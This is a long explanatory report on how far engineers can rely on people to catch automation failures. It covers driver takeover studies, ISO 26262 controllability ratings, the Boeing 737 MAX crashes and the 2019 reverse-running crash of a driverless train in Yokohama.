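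In the team's statistical model, the odds of a takeover were about 15 times higher by day than at night, and about nine times higher for hazards in plain view than for hazards that were hidden at first. Both figures are rough because the study had only 48 drivers. Darkness and obstructions also hamper a car's cameras, so the driver and the automation may share these weaknesses, as with low sun in the earlier example.

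Experiments like this almost inevitably teach people to expect failures. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), another simulator study, the car headed towards a motorcycle in every automated trial, and the researchers had warned participants that the system might cause a collision. Car owners may go months without seeing a serious failure. The test-track drivers in 2018 had half an hour of reliable automation first, and they did worse than Wang and colleagues' drivers. This is consistent with reliability increasing trust, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure that this was the reason.

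### What driver monitoring improves

Driver monitoring is meant to keep people watching. *Test procedure for the evaluation of partially automated driving HMI* describes a European regulation for level 2 cars that require hands on the wheel. When the driver lets go, the car must show a visual warning after 15 seconds, add a sound or vibration after another 15, and switch off the automation 30 seconds after that, by which time a car travelling at 120 km/h has covered two kilometres.

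Keeping their hands on the wheel seems to help drivers react to failures. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers reacted faster to silent failures during hands-on than hands-off automation. But some carmakers sell level 2 systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel, and BMW received approval for one in Germany in 2023.

The evidence on where hands-off drivers look is mixed. German studies comparing hands-on and hands-off systems found that hands-off drivers were no less visually attentive. But *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* cites research in which hands-off drivers looked less at the centre of the road and glanced less often at safety-critical areas. These findings could both be right if supervising an automated car changes where people look even when their hands are on the wheel.

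Monitoring can also cause unintended handovers. Another driver in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* found it hard to show the car that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching off Tesla's Autopilot. An injury from such a handover would count towards e in the exposure formula.

Monitoring therefore improves the first step, watching, more than the later ones. A camera can detect that a driver is looking at a stationary car, but not whether the driver realises the automation will hit it. The 2018 test-track drivers crashed even though the reminders had kept them watching.

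Better attention should eventually reduce crashes, but US crash reports cannot show whether partial automation has done so. Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, analysed 2,380 reports that companies had filed with the US road safety regulator between 2021 and July 2024. Most of the crashes happened in daylight and clear weather, perhaps because people drive most in those conditions. The reports do not include the total miles driven with automation switched on, so they cannot be used to calculate a crash rate. They also omit crashes that a driver or the automation prevented.

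Insurers know how many cars they cover, so they can compare claim rates for similar cars with and without partial automation. But a lower rate for cars with it wouldn't prove that supervised automation caused the difference because, as with Tesla's mileage figures, the cars and their owners may differ in other ways. Claims also may not show whether the automation was on. A convincing test would compare similar drivers in the same model, on the same roads, with the automation on and off.

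### Oversight that exists only on paper

Some human checks fail because the person has no real chance to change the outcome. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* uses the term quasi-automation for systems in which people rubber-stamp a machine's decisions. It gives the example of an Amazon recruiting tool that scored applicants from 1 to 5 and discriminated against women. Recruiters had so many applicants and so little time that they had little say in whom to interview.

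The paper also describes an English local authority that used software to predict which older people were at risk of falling. Under data protection law, the decisions could not rest on the software alone, and the team considered two ways to involve a person. A care practitioner could read each selected person's case notes and confirm or reject the prediction, or staff could use a spreadsheet to remove people who were ineligible because they had died or already lived in a care home. The spreadsheet would not catch people whose risk the software had misjudged. Neither check would find anyone the software had wrongly left off the list.

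Chiodo and colleagues formally distinguish three arrangements of person and machine (trivial monitoring, endpoint action and involved interaction). They sort failures in these arrangements into five categories, depending on whether the fault lies in the machine, the workflow, the interface between person and machine, the person, or outside pressures such as bad laws and unreasonable workplace demands. They expect each arrangement to have its own weak points.

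| Arrangement | What the person can do | Likely weak points |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the machine continue or stop it | Fatigue, excessive trust, lack of courage or authority to stop it |
| Endpoint action | Make one decision at the end | Output that the person cannot understand, too little time, no second check on the person's judgment |
| Involved interaction | Answer questions throughout the process | Unclear roles, fatigue, biases that build up, many small answers that barely affect the result |

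The categories come from ethics consultations with start-ups and from earlier research. They are useful as a checklist, but they don't show how often each failure happens.

An arrangement can also move from one row of the table to another. Chiodo and colleagues discuss the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, whose scores fed into decisions that people nominally made. The courts still treated the process as automated, which in the paper's terms reduced an endpoint action to trivial monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues recommend involving people earlier and more often so that they can question the factors behind a decision, but this makes it harder to work out afterwards whether a person or the machine caused a mistake.

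An organisation could measure its reviewers' catch rate directly by planting known errors and counting how many they correct. But Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planting only a few errors and disclosing them afterwards might avoid that problem.

### When a person is worth relying on

Relying on people is hardest to justify when designers assume that people are good at catching failures. Chiodo and colleagues warn of a two-way deferral, in which people trust the machine while its designers count on people for safety. Suppose a company releases a car because it expects drivers to catch 99% of its failures, but they actually catch 85%. Drivers will miss 15 times as many failures as the company planned for. If the company had assumed no help from drivers, it might have added another sensor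 or delayed the release.

The best argument for keeping a human fallback is that even an imperfect check stops many failures. In Wang and colleagues' study, drivers responded to most of the failures even though the car gave them no alarm. Waymo's simulations, described earlier, suggest that trained operators prevented more contacts than occurred under their supervision. People can also deal with situations that no designer foresaw. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that few engineering solutions would work without the variability of human performance, which engineers tend to treat as a liability. Bainbridge similarly noted that written procedures cannot cover every possibility, so operators have to fill in the gaps.

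These arguments are compatible. Passengers are far safer with a driver who catches 85% of failures than with no driver in the same car, but having that driver is still a poor reason to release a car that fails often.

People are most useful as a fallback when failures are obvious and leave plenty of time to respond, and when they have practised for those failures, expect them and have the authority to act. Test drivers on short shifts can meet most of these conditions, as can plant operators who have several minutes to diagnose a fault. A commuter supervising a car that has driven perfectly for a year meets few of them, especially at night. In Uber's fatal test crash in 2018, the car warned its operator only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for even an attentive person to react to the warning.

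Bainbridge wrote that systems need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, for failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning. She did not recommend better-trained operators for these failures. She concluded that nobody should build such a system if a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

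## How safety standards count on a person

Engineers have to decide how far they can rely on a driver long before anyone drives the car. For electronic systems in road vehicles, they usually do this under ISO 26262, an international standard for preventing harm from malfunctions. The more easily people could avoid harm if a part malfunctioned, the less strict the requirements for that part. If a carmaker removes the driver, an unchanged part may need to meet stricter requirements.

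### Rating one hazard

An ISO 26262 analysis starts with something the vehicle might do wrong, such as leaving its lane, and a driving situation in which that might happen. Analysts then give three ratings, which Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, explain in a study for the US transport department:

- Severity (S) runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that are fatal or that the victim may not survive.
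- Exposure (E) runs from E0 to E4 and rates how likely the vehicle is to be in that driving situation.
- Controllability (C) runs from C0 to C3 and rates how easily the people involved could avoid the harm by reacting in time. C0 is the easiest. The people involved can include passengers and bystanders as well as the driver.

This E is much narrower than a user's exposure to failure. A car that spends hours a day on motorways gets E4 for motorway driving even if its steering never fails. The user's exposure also depends on how often the steering fails and on what stops a failure from causing harm.

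Together, the three ratings determine the integrity level that the part must meet, from A to D, with D the strictest. Below A comes QM, for "quality management", which means that ordinary quality control is enough. For the most severe injuries (S3), the levels are:

| Likelihood of the driving situation | C1, simply controllable | C2, normally controllable | C3, difficult or impossible to control |
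|---|---|---|---|
| E1, very low | QM | QM | A |
| E2, low | QM | A | B |
| E3, medium | A | B | C |
| E4, high | B | C | D |

Suppose a car's lane centring, which steers it along the middle of its lane, switches off without warning on a motorway bend. The car could hit another vehicle at high speed (S3), and it spends much of its time on motorways (E4). If almost any driver could take the wheel and stay in lane, controllability is C1 and lane centring needs level B. If drivers would normally manage this but more of them would fail, controllability is C2 and the level is C. If the person in the driver's seat is asleep, or the car has no steering wheel, controllability is C3 and the level is D, even though the electronics are no more likely to fail than in the other cases.

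The standard's guidance gives rough figures for the share of drivers who can avoid the harm in each class: at least 99% for C1, at least 90% for C2, and less than 90% for C3. In both of the earlier experiments on unannounced failures, fewer than 90% of drivers avoided the harm, which would justify only C3 for failures like those.

Analysts repeat the rating for many driving situations and keep the strictest result. Brewer and colleagues used 48 situations for lane centring and 201 for hydraulic brakes. A potentially fatal hazard can still be rated A or QM if the situation is rare or people can easily control it. A companion study, *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), identified five safety goals and 47 functional safety requirements for lane centring. Each safety goal takes its integrity level from the hazard it addresses,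 so an optimistic controllability rating can weaken many of the requirements that follow from that goal.

### The same hazards at different levels of automation

Brewer and colleagues compared the integrity levels for lane centring across SAE's levels of automation. They split level 2 into two categories because they considered it foreseeable that some drivers would stop paying attention, regardless of the instructions in the owner's manual.

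| Hazard | Level 1, or level 2 with an engaged driver | Level 2 with a disengaged driver, or levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Steers too little and leaves the lane | B | D |
| Steers too much and leaves the lane | D | D |
| Switches off unexpectedly | B | D |
| Hands over control badly | B | D (at levels 4 and 5, only if a person can take over) |
| Interferes with other vehicle systems | B | D |

The ratings for four of the five hazards rise from B to D when nobody can be relied on to take over immediately. The fifth hazard, in which the system itself steers the car out of its lane, is rated D even with an engaged driver. Removing the driver doesn't change that requirement because the analysts had already relied so little on the driver.

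The D ratings for higher levels of automation depend on two assumptions. Brewer and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on controllability at levels 4 and 5, so they assumed C3, the most cautious class. They also assumed that no other system in the car would make up for the failure, so a manufacturer with a sufficiently independent backup might be able to justify a lower rating. The table shows how much the ratings depend on the driver, but not how much more dangerous a driverless car would be.

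The choice between the two columns matters a great deal for level 2 cars, because a carmaker that assumes an engaged driver can build most of lane centring to level B. Brewer and colleagues suggest assuming a disengaged driver unless the car can reliably check that the driver is engaged, and note that the monitoring system would need its own safety assessment. Even a monitor that reliably detects whether drivers are looking at the road may not show whether they will act.

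### Parts that were rated with a driver in mind

Removing the driver also affects parts that have nothing to do with automation. Brewer and colleagues rated ordinary steering and brakes on the assumption that an engaged driver would notice a malfunction and quickly deal with it. They rated the sudden loss of power steering at level B. After that loss, the mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels still works, so the driver can steer without the motor's help.

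If the same model of motor were used in a car that steers itself, nobody would be holding the wheel when it failed. If analysts had chosen level B because a driver could cope, changing the controllability rating to C3 would raise the level to C or D, depending on the other two ratings. Brewer and colleagues warn carmakers to check whether a single electronic fault in the steering or brakes could cause the automation that relies on them to violate its safety goals.

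A rating can also depend on whether the driver has another working system to use. When a brake malfunction makes the car swerve, the driver can steer to correct it, so the hazard gets a B. The same swerve gets a D when the steering causes it, because braking individual wheels provides very little steering.

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, warn that a company adding automation to an existing vehicle may never see these assumptions. The vehicle's maker did the original analysis and may not share it. The company can then point to parts that all meet ISO 26262 without knowing what the driver was supposed to do when one failed. Koopman, Kane and Black list several things that drivers do:

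- press the brake pedal much harder after losing power assistance
- control the car after a tyre bursts
- find a way to stop when debris has wrecked the windscreen
- pump the brakes by hand when the anti-lock system gives up on a slippery road
- steer by starlight after the headlights fail at speed

Some of these actions are easy to overlook because drivers do them without instructions. For example, a driver can peer through the undamaged part of a windscreen, but camera-based automation may have no equivalent.

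Koopman, Kane and Black recommend obtaining the original assumptions or reverse engineering them. The company then has to show that the automation can do what the driver would have done, or find another argument for safety. If it can't get the assumptions, it should analyse how each vehicle part could fail and treat defects reported in similar production cars as realistic possibilities. These include a drivetrain that reports the opposite of the car's direction of travel. This approach can still miss failures that nobody reported because drivers always handled them so well.

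### An unmanned vehicle behind roadworks

Companies rarely publish their hazard analyses, but a German project published one for an unmanned vehicle that protects mobile roadworks on motorway hard shoulders. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) describes how the vehicle follows a maintenance vehicle at up to 12 km/h, usually about 90 metres behind. A person drives it to and from the site, but nobody is on board while it works.

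With a driver on board, unintended acceleration in a convoy is rated S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and C0 for controllability, so it needs only ordinary quality control. The team reasoned that the heavy vehicle would speed up slowly and the driver would instinctively brake. When the vehicle is unmanned and halted on the hard shoulder, unintended slow acceleration could roll it into the next lane, where a car might hit it. This hazard has the same severity and exposure ratings but is rated C1 for controllability, so it requires level B. The two situations also differ in speed and in what the vehicle might collide with, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of what the driver contributes.

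The unmanned vehicle gets C1 instead of C3 because passing motorists can see it drifting and brake or steer around it. The team gives C2 if a lorry hides it from the lorry behind. The safety argument now relies on strangers to prevent the crash, without their knowledge. Detecting and stopping for obstacles needs no integrity level, because the vehicle moves so slowly that people can generally avoid harm themselves, for instance by stepping out of its way.

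A driverless car carrying passengers at normal speed would get far less of this help. Stolte and colleagues say controllability is generally very low for level 4 and 5 vehicles with passengers.

The project also shows how engineers can recover some controllability without bringing back a driver. Staying on the hard shoulder originally required level D throughout the chain of sensors, software and steering. The team then limited how far the automation could turn the wheels. A faulty vehicle would now enter the next lane more slowly, giving other drivers more time to react, so the requirement for staying on the hard shoulder fell to B. Level D, the strictest level, applied instead to the steering limit, which was a simpler function than the full chain.

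Unintended steering was rated C3 and level D even with a person at the wheel. The team cited the steering manufacturer's experience that no driver can control a failure that turns the wheels all the way. The rating matches the US finding that excessive steering needs level D at every level of automation.

The severity and controllability ratings came entirely from experts' judgment. Stolte and colleagues needed several rounds of discussion to agree on them, even for a slow vehicle confined to the edge of the road. They warn that relying only on experts could leave out dangerous scenarios. A robotaxi in a city would encounter many more dangerous scenarios than that vehicle.

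### Harm without a malfunction

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262, 2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. It does not cover how well a system performs when it works as designed. If the camera works but the software mistakes a white lorry for bright sky, no part has malfunctioned. A supervising driver covers for such mistakes as well as for broken parts, so a manufacturer that removes the driver and uses only ISO 26262 would account for only part of what the driver did.

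A separate standard, ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers harm from inadequate specifications, the limits of sensors and software, and foreseeable misuse, such as a driver watching a film while using a level 2 system. Engineers look for situations that could trigger dangerous behaviour, change the design or restrict its use, and test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to search for dangerous situations nobody has thought of, which is much harder than working through a list of possible component failures.

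*Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, treats the two subjects separately, alongside UL 4600, a standard for assessing the safety of autonomous products. In July 2024, ISO marked the 2018 edition of its functional safety standard for revision, but that edition remains the published version until a new one replaces it.

Rules for automated driving now require manufacturers to consider more than malfunctions. The European Union (EU) requires makers of fully automated vehicles to document that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime. The EU added specifications for automated valet parking in 2026.

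The UN rules adopted in June 2026 cover automated driving systems at level 3 and above. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The rules rely more on this safety case, the company's safety management and on-road monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to the session reports published with UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

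The UN benchmark is a competent driver, not a supervised automated car. If a driver and the automation together cause fewer injuries than a competent driver alone, a driverless version could meet the benchmark and still expose its passengers to more risk than the supervised version did.

For features that still need a fallback user, the UN rules require the system to verify that the user is ready before handing over control, AUTOCRYPT reports. This check replaces part of the old assumption. The UN forum also amended about 90 existing vehicle regulations so that they still apply to automated vehicles, including those without driver controls, UN News reports. Manufacturers still have to find the assumptions about drivers in their own hazard analyses.

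UN Regulation 185, one of the two new instruments, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, and governments then had six months to object (United Nations, 2026), so it could not be adopted before late January 2027. Officials are still discussing how to apply the rules. *Workshops on ADS Implementation* (WADS, 2026) covers the first workshop on the subject, held on 15 October.

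### The credit given to a plant operator

In layers of protection analysis, engineers at chemical plants estimate how often something will go wrong and multiply that by the chance that each independent safeguard fails. One such safeguard can be an operator who responds to an alarm. By convention, engineers usually assume that the operator will fail one time in ten, even with a clear procedure and several minutes to act.

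Suppose a faulty gauge would cause a tank to overfill once every ten years without safeguards. An operator who responds to a separate high-level alarm fails one time in ten, and an automatic shut-off valve fails one time in a hundred. With both in place, the tank overfills 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. Without the operator, it would overfill once in 1,000 years. To restore the original rate, the valve would have to fail only one time in a thousand. Under IEC 61508, the general safety standard that ISO adapted for cars, that is one integrity level higher.

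As noted earlier, Britain's safety regulator gives no such credit to operators who rely on the control system's own sensor.

Car drivers can get more credit than plant operators, although they have less training and often only a second or two to act. A C1 controllability rating in ISO 26262 implies that no more than one driver in a hundred would fail to avoid the harm. This may be reasonable for a simple task, such as holding the wheel straight when power steering fails, but it is much harder to justify when the driver has to notice a silent failure after an hour of uneventful automated driving. The comparison with plant operators is approximate, because ISO 26262 assigns classes instead of multiplying probabilities, but it shows why a controllability rating needs evidence from drivers in realistic conditions.

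### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, in 2018 and 2019, showed the danger of testing an assumed human response in conditions that are too simple. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but a high reading from either one was enough to activate MCAS.

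Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later, and it kept restarting unless the crew used separate cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, the motor that moves the stabiliser.

Boeing rated an unintended activation "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The NTSB, the US accident investigator, explains in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* that this rating relied on pilots recognising the problem and responding promptly. Boeing expected them to notice the trim wheel turning, the change in flight path or the extra force on the controls. If the movement continued, it expected them to follow the runaway stabiliser procedure and use the cutout switches. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the FAA, the US aviation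 regulator.

Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator, but simulated only the stabiliser movement, not the faulty sensor that could cause it. On the real flights, the sensor fault also made the captain's control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. So the crews had to work out which of several apparent problems to deal with first.

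Three crews faced this combination, and their responses all differed:

- On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the crew countered several nose-down movements and then used the cutout switches. The captain turned the electric trim back on, the problem returned, and he switched it off again. The crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight and landed.
- On the same aircraft's next flight, a different crew countered more than 20 automatic movements but did not fully counter the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.
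- On an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the crew apparently used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling on the controls. Flight data suggest that they later turned the electric trim back on. MCAS activated again, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

The FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off, but the second crash, in Ethiopia, still happened four months later.

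Working from preliminary accident reports, the NTSB found that none of the three crews, including the one that landed safely, had responded as Boeing assumed. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple warnings could affect pilots' responses. The faulty sensor caused the failure and also lowered the catch rate, c, by giving pilots other problems to sort out. A catch rate measured with stabiliser movement alone could not reflect that drop.

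The investigators recommended that the FAA require manufacturers of all large passenger aircraft to reconsider such assumptions, taking every relevant warning into account. They also asked the agency to develop validated methods for testing how pilots recognise and respond to failures. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and the industry had found that no method existed for estimating how likely human error is with a particular aircraft design.

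## How one broken wire injured passengers on a driverless train

On the evening of 1 June 2019, a driverless train at Shin-Sugita station in Yokohama set off in the wrong direction and hit the end of the track, 24.5 metres away, at about 25 km/h. The crash injured 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021). It began with one broken wire, which was a single point of failure (a part whose failure alone can cause harm) because none of the train's automatic checks caught the break and there was no driver to brake.

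The Kanazawa Seaside Line, which runs rubber-tyred trains on a concrete track, opened in 1989 with drivers. Its trains began driving automatically in 1992 with crew still aboard, and started running without crew in 1994.

### From a worn wire to a collision

Two wires carried the direction signal to the train's three motor controllers. The outbound wire was live for travel away from Shin-Sugita, and the inbound wire was live for travel towards it. One of the two was always live while the train was running normally.

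The outbound wire lay in a cramped equipment room in the first car, in a bundle that had probably touched a steel edge since the train was built in 2013. The edge was rough from laser cutting and had no protective cover. The wire was a lightweight type with insulation only 0.4 mm thick. Over about 522,000 km, vibration very probably rubbed the insulation away until the wire short-circuited against the steel and burned through.

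The circuit breaker did not trip, because it also supplied the motor controllers and was rated at 15 amps. The investigators estimated that about 65 amps flowed through it for 0.27 seconds, too briefly to trip it. A separate 5-amp breaker for the direction wires would very probably have tripped and applied the emergency brake.

The wire broke during an earlier trip, and the train carried passengers for at least another half hour without any sign of trouble. When neither wire was live, the motor controllers kept the last direction they had received.

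| Departure | Outbound wire | Inbound wire | Direction the motors used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19:15, outbound | Live, then broken | Dead | Outbound, from memory after the break | Normal trip |
| 19:43, inbound | Broken | Live | Inbound | Normal trip |
| 20:15, outbound | Broken | Dead | Inbound, from memory | Drove into the end stop |

The fault didn't show on the first trip because of the memory, and the second trip didn't use the broken wire. On the third trip, the controllers still had the inbound direction stored when the order to depart arrived, so they drove the train backwards at full power.

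The train's event recorder had logged the loss of voltage on the 19:15 trip. Sixteen seconds before the last departure, it also logged that neither direction wire was live. Investigators found these entries afterwards, but no equipment used them to hold the train at the platform.

### Why the station equipment let the train leave

At 20:14:40, the station equipment ordered the train to switch to outbound, and a second later it received a reply that the train was set to outbound. Because the reply matched the order, the equipment sent the command to depart at 20:14:55. The operator said the next day that data transmission had been normal (The Japan Times, 2019). That was true, but the reply came from the wires that select which end's driving desk is active. Those wires were working and had selected the outbound desk, so the reply was "outbound" even though the motors had not switched direction.

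The original design took the reply from the direction wires. The operator and the vehicle maker changed this because the automation could back up a train that had stopped slightly too far along a platform. Backing up switched the direction wires without a new order from the station, so a reply taken from those wires would not have matched the station's order and would have produced an error. Taking the reply from the desk wires avoided these false alarms, but it also prevented the station from detecting a real fault in the direction wires.

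A status signal is useful only if it changes when the thing it describes changes. Suppose a manager emails a warehouse to send a lorry north, and the mail server returns an automatic receipt. The receipt shows that the message arrived, but it would look the same if the lorry went south. Feedback from the direction wires would have shown which direction the motors were being commanded to run. The system also has to measure which way the wheels are turning to detect which way the train is moving.

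The train had a detector that compared the wheels' rotation with the direction wires and applied the emergency brake if they disagreed for more than a second at speeds between 3 and 20 km/h. But it worked only when one of the direction wires was live. The broken wire that sent the train backwards therefore also disabled the detector, which made this a common-cause failure as well.

### Which checks could have helped

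The table lists the checks roughly in the order they could have acted. Some were missing, and others existed but could not handle this fault.

| Check | Why it didn't help | What an effective check would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Space or covering between wire and steel | The bundle touched a bare edge | Space would have prevented the break; covering might only have delayed it |
| Inspection after wiring | Nobody inspected this spot, which was hard to see | Probably detected the contact before the train entered service |
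| Routine inspection | It did not examine wires individually | Detected the wear, but only by undoing many connections, which could cause new faults |
| Circuit breaker | Its rating was too high for the direction wires | Very probably stopped the train on the earlier trip |
| Motor controllers' response to a lost signal | They used the remembered direction | Kept the train from moving |
| Reply to the station | It came from the wrong wires | Detected the fault and blocked the departure |
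| Backward-running detector | It needed a live direction wire | Stopped the train soon after it moved |
| Overrun protection | The signal changed too late | Braked the train, if the signal had changed much earlier |
| End stop | It was built for impacts of up to 10 km/h, with the train braking | Softened the impact |

Covering the steel edge might not have protected the wire. In the investigators' vibration test, wires rubbing against a covered edge developed flaws about as deep as those in wires rubbing against a bare one. The train had passed a monthly inspection 11 days before the accident and a shorter one two days before.

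The overrun protection was meant for arriving trains that fail to stop. Once the train had switched to outbound, only the antenna in the first car, farthest from the end stop, was active. The last car hit the stop when that antenna was still 86 mm short of the protected section, and the equipment then needed another half-second to recognise the new signal. The emergency brake came on only because the impact jolted a door open.

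A 2019 interim summary from a panel at Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), *「無人で自動運転を行う鉄軌道の事故防止に関する検討会」中間とりまとめ*, found that a train with the same broken wire would not have moved on any line run by the country's six other operators of driverless trains, because their motor controllers already needed a direction signal to drive the motors.

### Could a person have braked in time?

A driver would probably not have prevented the train from starting backwards, because the driver's controls send power commands to the same motor controllers. But a driver might have stopped it before it hit anything.

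The operator's own account, in MLIT's *無人で自動運転を行う鉄軌道の事故防止に関する検討会（第３回）* (2019), puts the time from first movement to 25 km/h at about 7.5 seconds. The last moment for braking can be estimated from the distance. If a train accelerates at a for t seconds and then brakes at b, it travels:

distance = ½ × a × t² × (1 + a ÷ b)

Reaching 25 km/h in 24.5 metres takes a steady acceleration of about 0.98 m/s². The emergency brake of a comparable Japanese train slows it at 1.3 m/s². At those rates, the train had to start slowing within about 5.3 seconds to stop short of the end. Brake pressure took about 0.4 seconds to build up, according to the recorder, so a person would have had roughly five seconds to act.

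Someone who responded in 2.72 seconds, the average in the takeover studies described earlier, would have stopped the train after about eight metres. A driver looking out of the front would also have had a clear cue, because the platform would have been moving past the wrong way. But some people respond much more slowly than average, and a driver who had never seen a train reverse by itself might have hesitated.

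The Japan Transport Safety Board notes that railways expect the crew of a staffed train to notice backward running and make an emergency stop. This suggests that an attentive driver at the controls would probably have prevented the collision. The Board's tests reproduced the short circuit and the reversal but did not measure how crews react, so how often drivers would catch this failure is unknown. An attendant's chances would have depended on where they were standing, since someone helping a passenger in the middle of the train might not have reached a brake in five seconds.

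A working backward-running detector would have stopped the train sooner than the average person would have. The train would have reached 3 km/h in just under a second, and the detector would have triggered a second later. On the same assumptions, the train would have stopped after about five metres.

The control-room staff had much less chance of preventing the crash. Two dispatchers watched all the trains and stations on displays, and a third watched power and other equipment. They had camera pictures of every platform and could stop an individual train remotely, but no alarm alerted them to this one. Their first indication of trouble was the emergency brake coming on, after the impact. A passenger then called from the train, and station staff reported the injuries. To stop the train in time, a dispatcher would have had to be watching the right platform among pictures from 14 stations, realise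 what was happening and send a stop command within about five seconds.

Staff at Shin-Sugita couldn't see the train from where they were, but they heard an unfamiliar noise and then the crash. They boarded about three minutes later and began helping passengers.

### How the design created the hazard

The new trains combined the circuit from the line's older trains with motor controllers from ordinary railways, and each design had worked safely in its original setting. On ordinary Japanese trains, the motors generally receive a power command only after a direction has been set, so a broken direction wire stops the train from moving even if its motor controllers have a direction memory. The line's older trains sent power and direction separately, but their controllers had no direction memory, so they too would have stayed still if the wire broke. The new trains had both separate commands and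 a direction memory, so a broken direction wire did not stop them from moving.

Ishida and Yamamoto's *Accident investigation of an automated guideway transit running in reverse at a terminal station* (2022) traces the fundamental cause to a motor control system based on those in earlier trains with drivers. Companies that add automation to an existing car face a similar problem, as described earlier.

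The companies disagreed about who was responsible for checking the combination. The operator believed the vehicle maker was responsible for the whole train, including its devices. The vehicle maker believed its job was to fit the devices together, and that each supplier was responsible for the safety of its own device. The operator had never replaced its trains, and the maker had never designed this type of train.

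They also misunderstood the devices. The vehicle maker thought the motor controllers used their memory only for braking, but the supplier's standard design used it for driving too. That supplier assumed that something else would check the direction before a power command arrived. The vehicle maker regarded the backward-running detector as an important protection against any unintended reversal, while the detector's supplier considered it a secondary function for trains that roll back slightly when starting uphill.

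The operator and the vehicle maker held 32 design reviews between December 2008 and June 2010, and 31 further design meetings included the device makers. Participants considered broken wires in some control circuits, but not in the one that set the direction. According to the specification for the motor controllers, the memory would keep the previous direction if both wires lost power. The specification didn't cover what would happen if a power command then arrived, and nobody worked it out.

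A failure mode and effects analysis might have caught this, since it would have had to cover a break in the direction wire. The Japan Transport Safety Board found that these analyses were uncommon for trains built for Japanese operators, whose designers relied more on experience and on parts with good records. A University of Tokyo specialist told the ministry's panel that Japanese railways mainly judge a new system by whether it is at least as safe as existing ones. He recommended adding failure mode analysis and fault trees for driverless trains. The Yokohama accident supports that advice, because the safety records of the separate parts did not show how they would behave together.

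### Drivers return for three months

Trains resumed on 4 June with drivers at the controls and gentler acceleration from stations. The City of Yokohama's *金沢シーサイドラインの列車事故について【報告】* (2019), a report to city councillors, put capacity at about 65% of normal. The operator had too few drivers to run a full service, so restoring the human fallback left passengers with fewer trains.

Before bringing back automatic driving, the operator made four changes:

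- The train can get permission to leave only if a direction wire is live. The reply to the station now comes from the direction wires, read at the far end of a loop through the train so that a break along the way shows up.
- The motor controllers do not drive unless exactly one direction wire is live.
- The emergency brake comes on if the wheels turn while both direction wires are dead.
- The automation can no longer back a train up after it overshoots a platform. Someone has to drive it back by hand.

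The first two changes keep the train at the platform, and the third stops it if it moves anyway. The fourth deals with another possible cause the panel identified, a faulty relay that swaps the two direction signals. Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute reviewed drawings and documents and judged all four changes effective. The operator also added protection around wires near metal edges on its other trains and carried out a hazard analysis of the automatic system.

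City of Yokohama's *金沢シーサイドライン 自動運転再開後の状況について【報告】* (2019) records that human supervision was then reduced in stages. Automatic driving resumed on 31 August with safety staff aboard. From 6 September the trains ran without staff, but people watched from the platforms at both ends of the line. That watch ended on 5 October, leaving only the control room. Five weeks is long enough to reveal a frequent fault, but not one that takes six years of vibration to develop, so the case for removing the staff rested mainly on the new checks.

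The Japan Transport Safety Board recommended that the ministry make rail companies and manufacturers agree on who is responsible for the whole system, analyse its hazards before designing it, and verify its safety afterwards.

### The record beyond one accident

The operator told reporters that the crash was the line's first accident since it opened in 1989, according to Japan Today. By the time of the crash, the line had run without crew for about 25 years. If daily ridership throughout that period was close to the 52,790 recorded in the 2018 financial year, the line carried about 480 million passengers without crew, and about one in every 28 million was injured.

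That figure is a very rough guide to the risk because it depends on one accident. One accident in 25 years is statistically compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 accidents per 25 years. In addition, a new train design entered service in 2011, so most of the accident-free years came from older trains that could not have failed in this way.

Other driverless lines have had accidents. Japan Today reports that a malfunction on an automated train in Osaka injured over 200 people in October 1993, and that investigators attributed it to a fault in the system.

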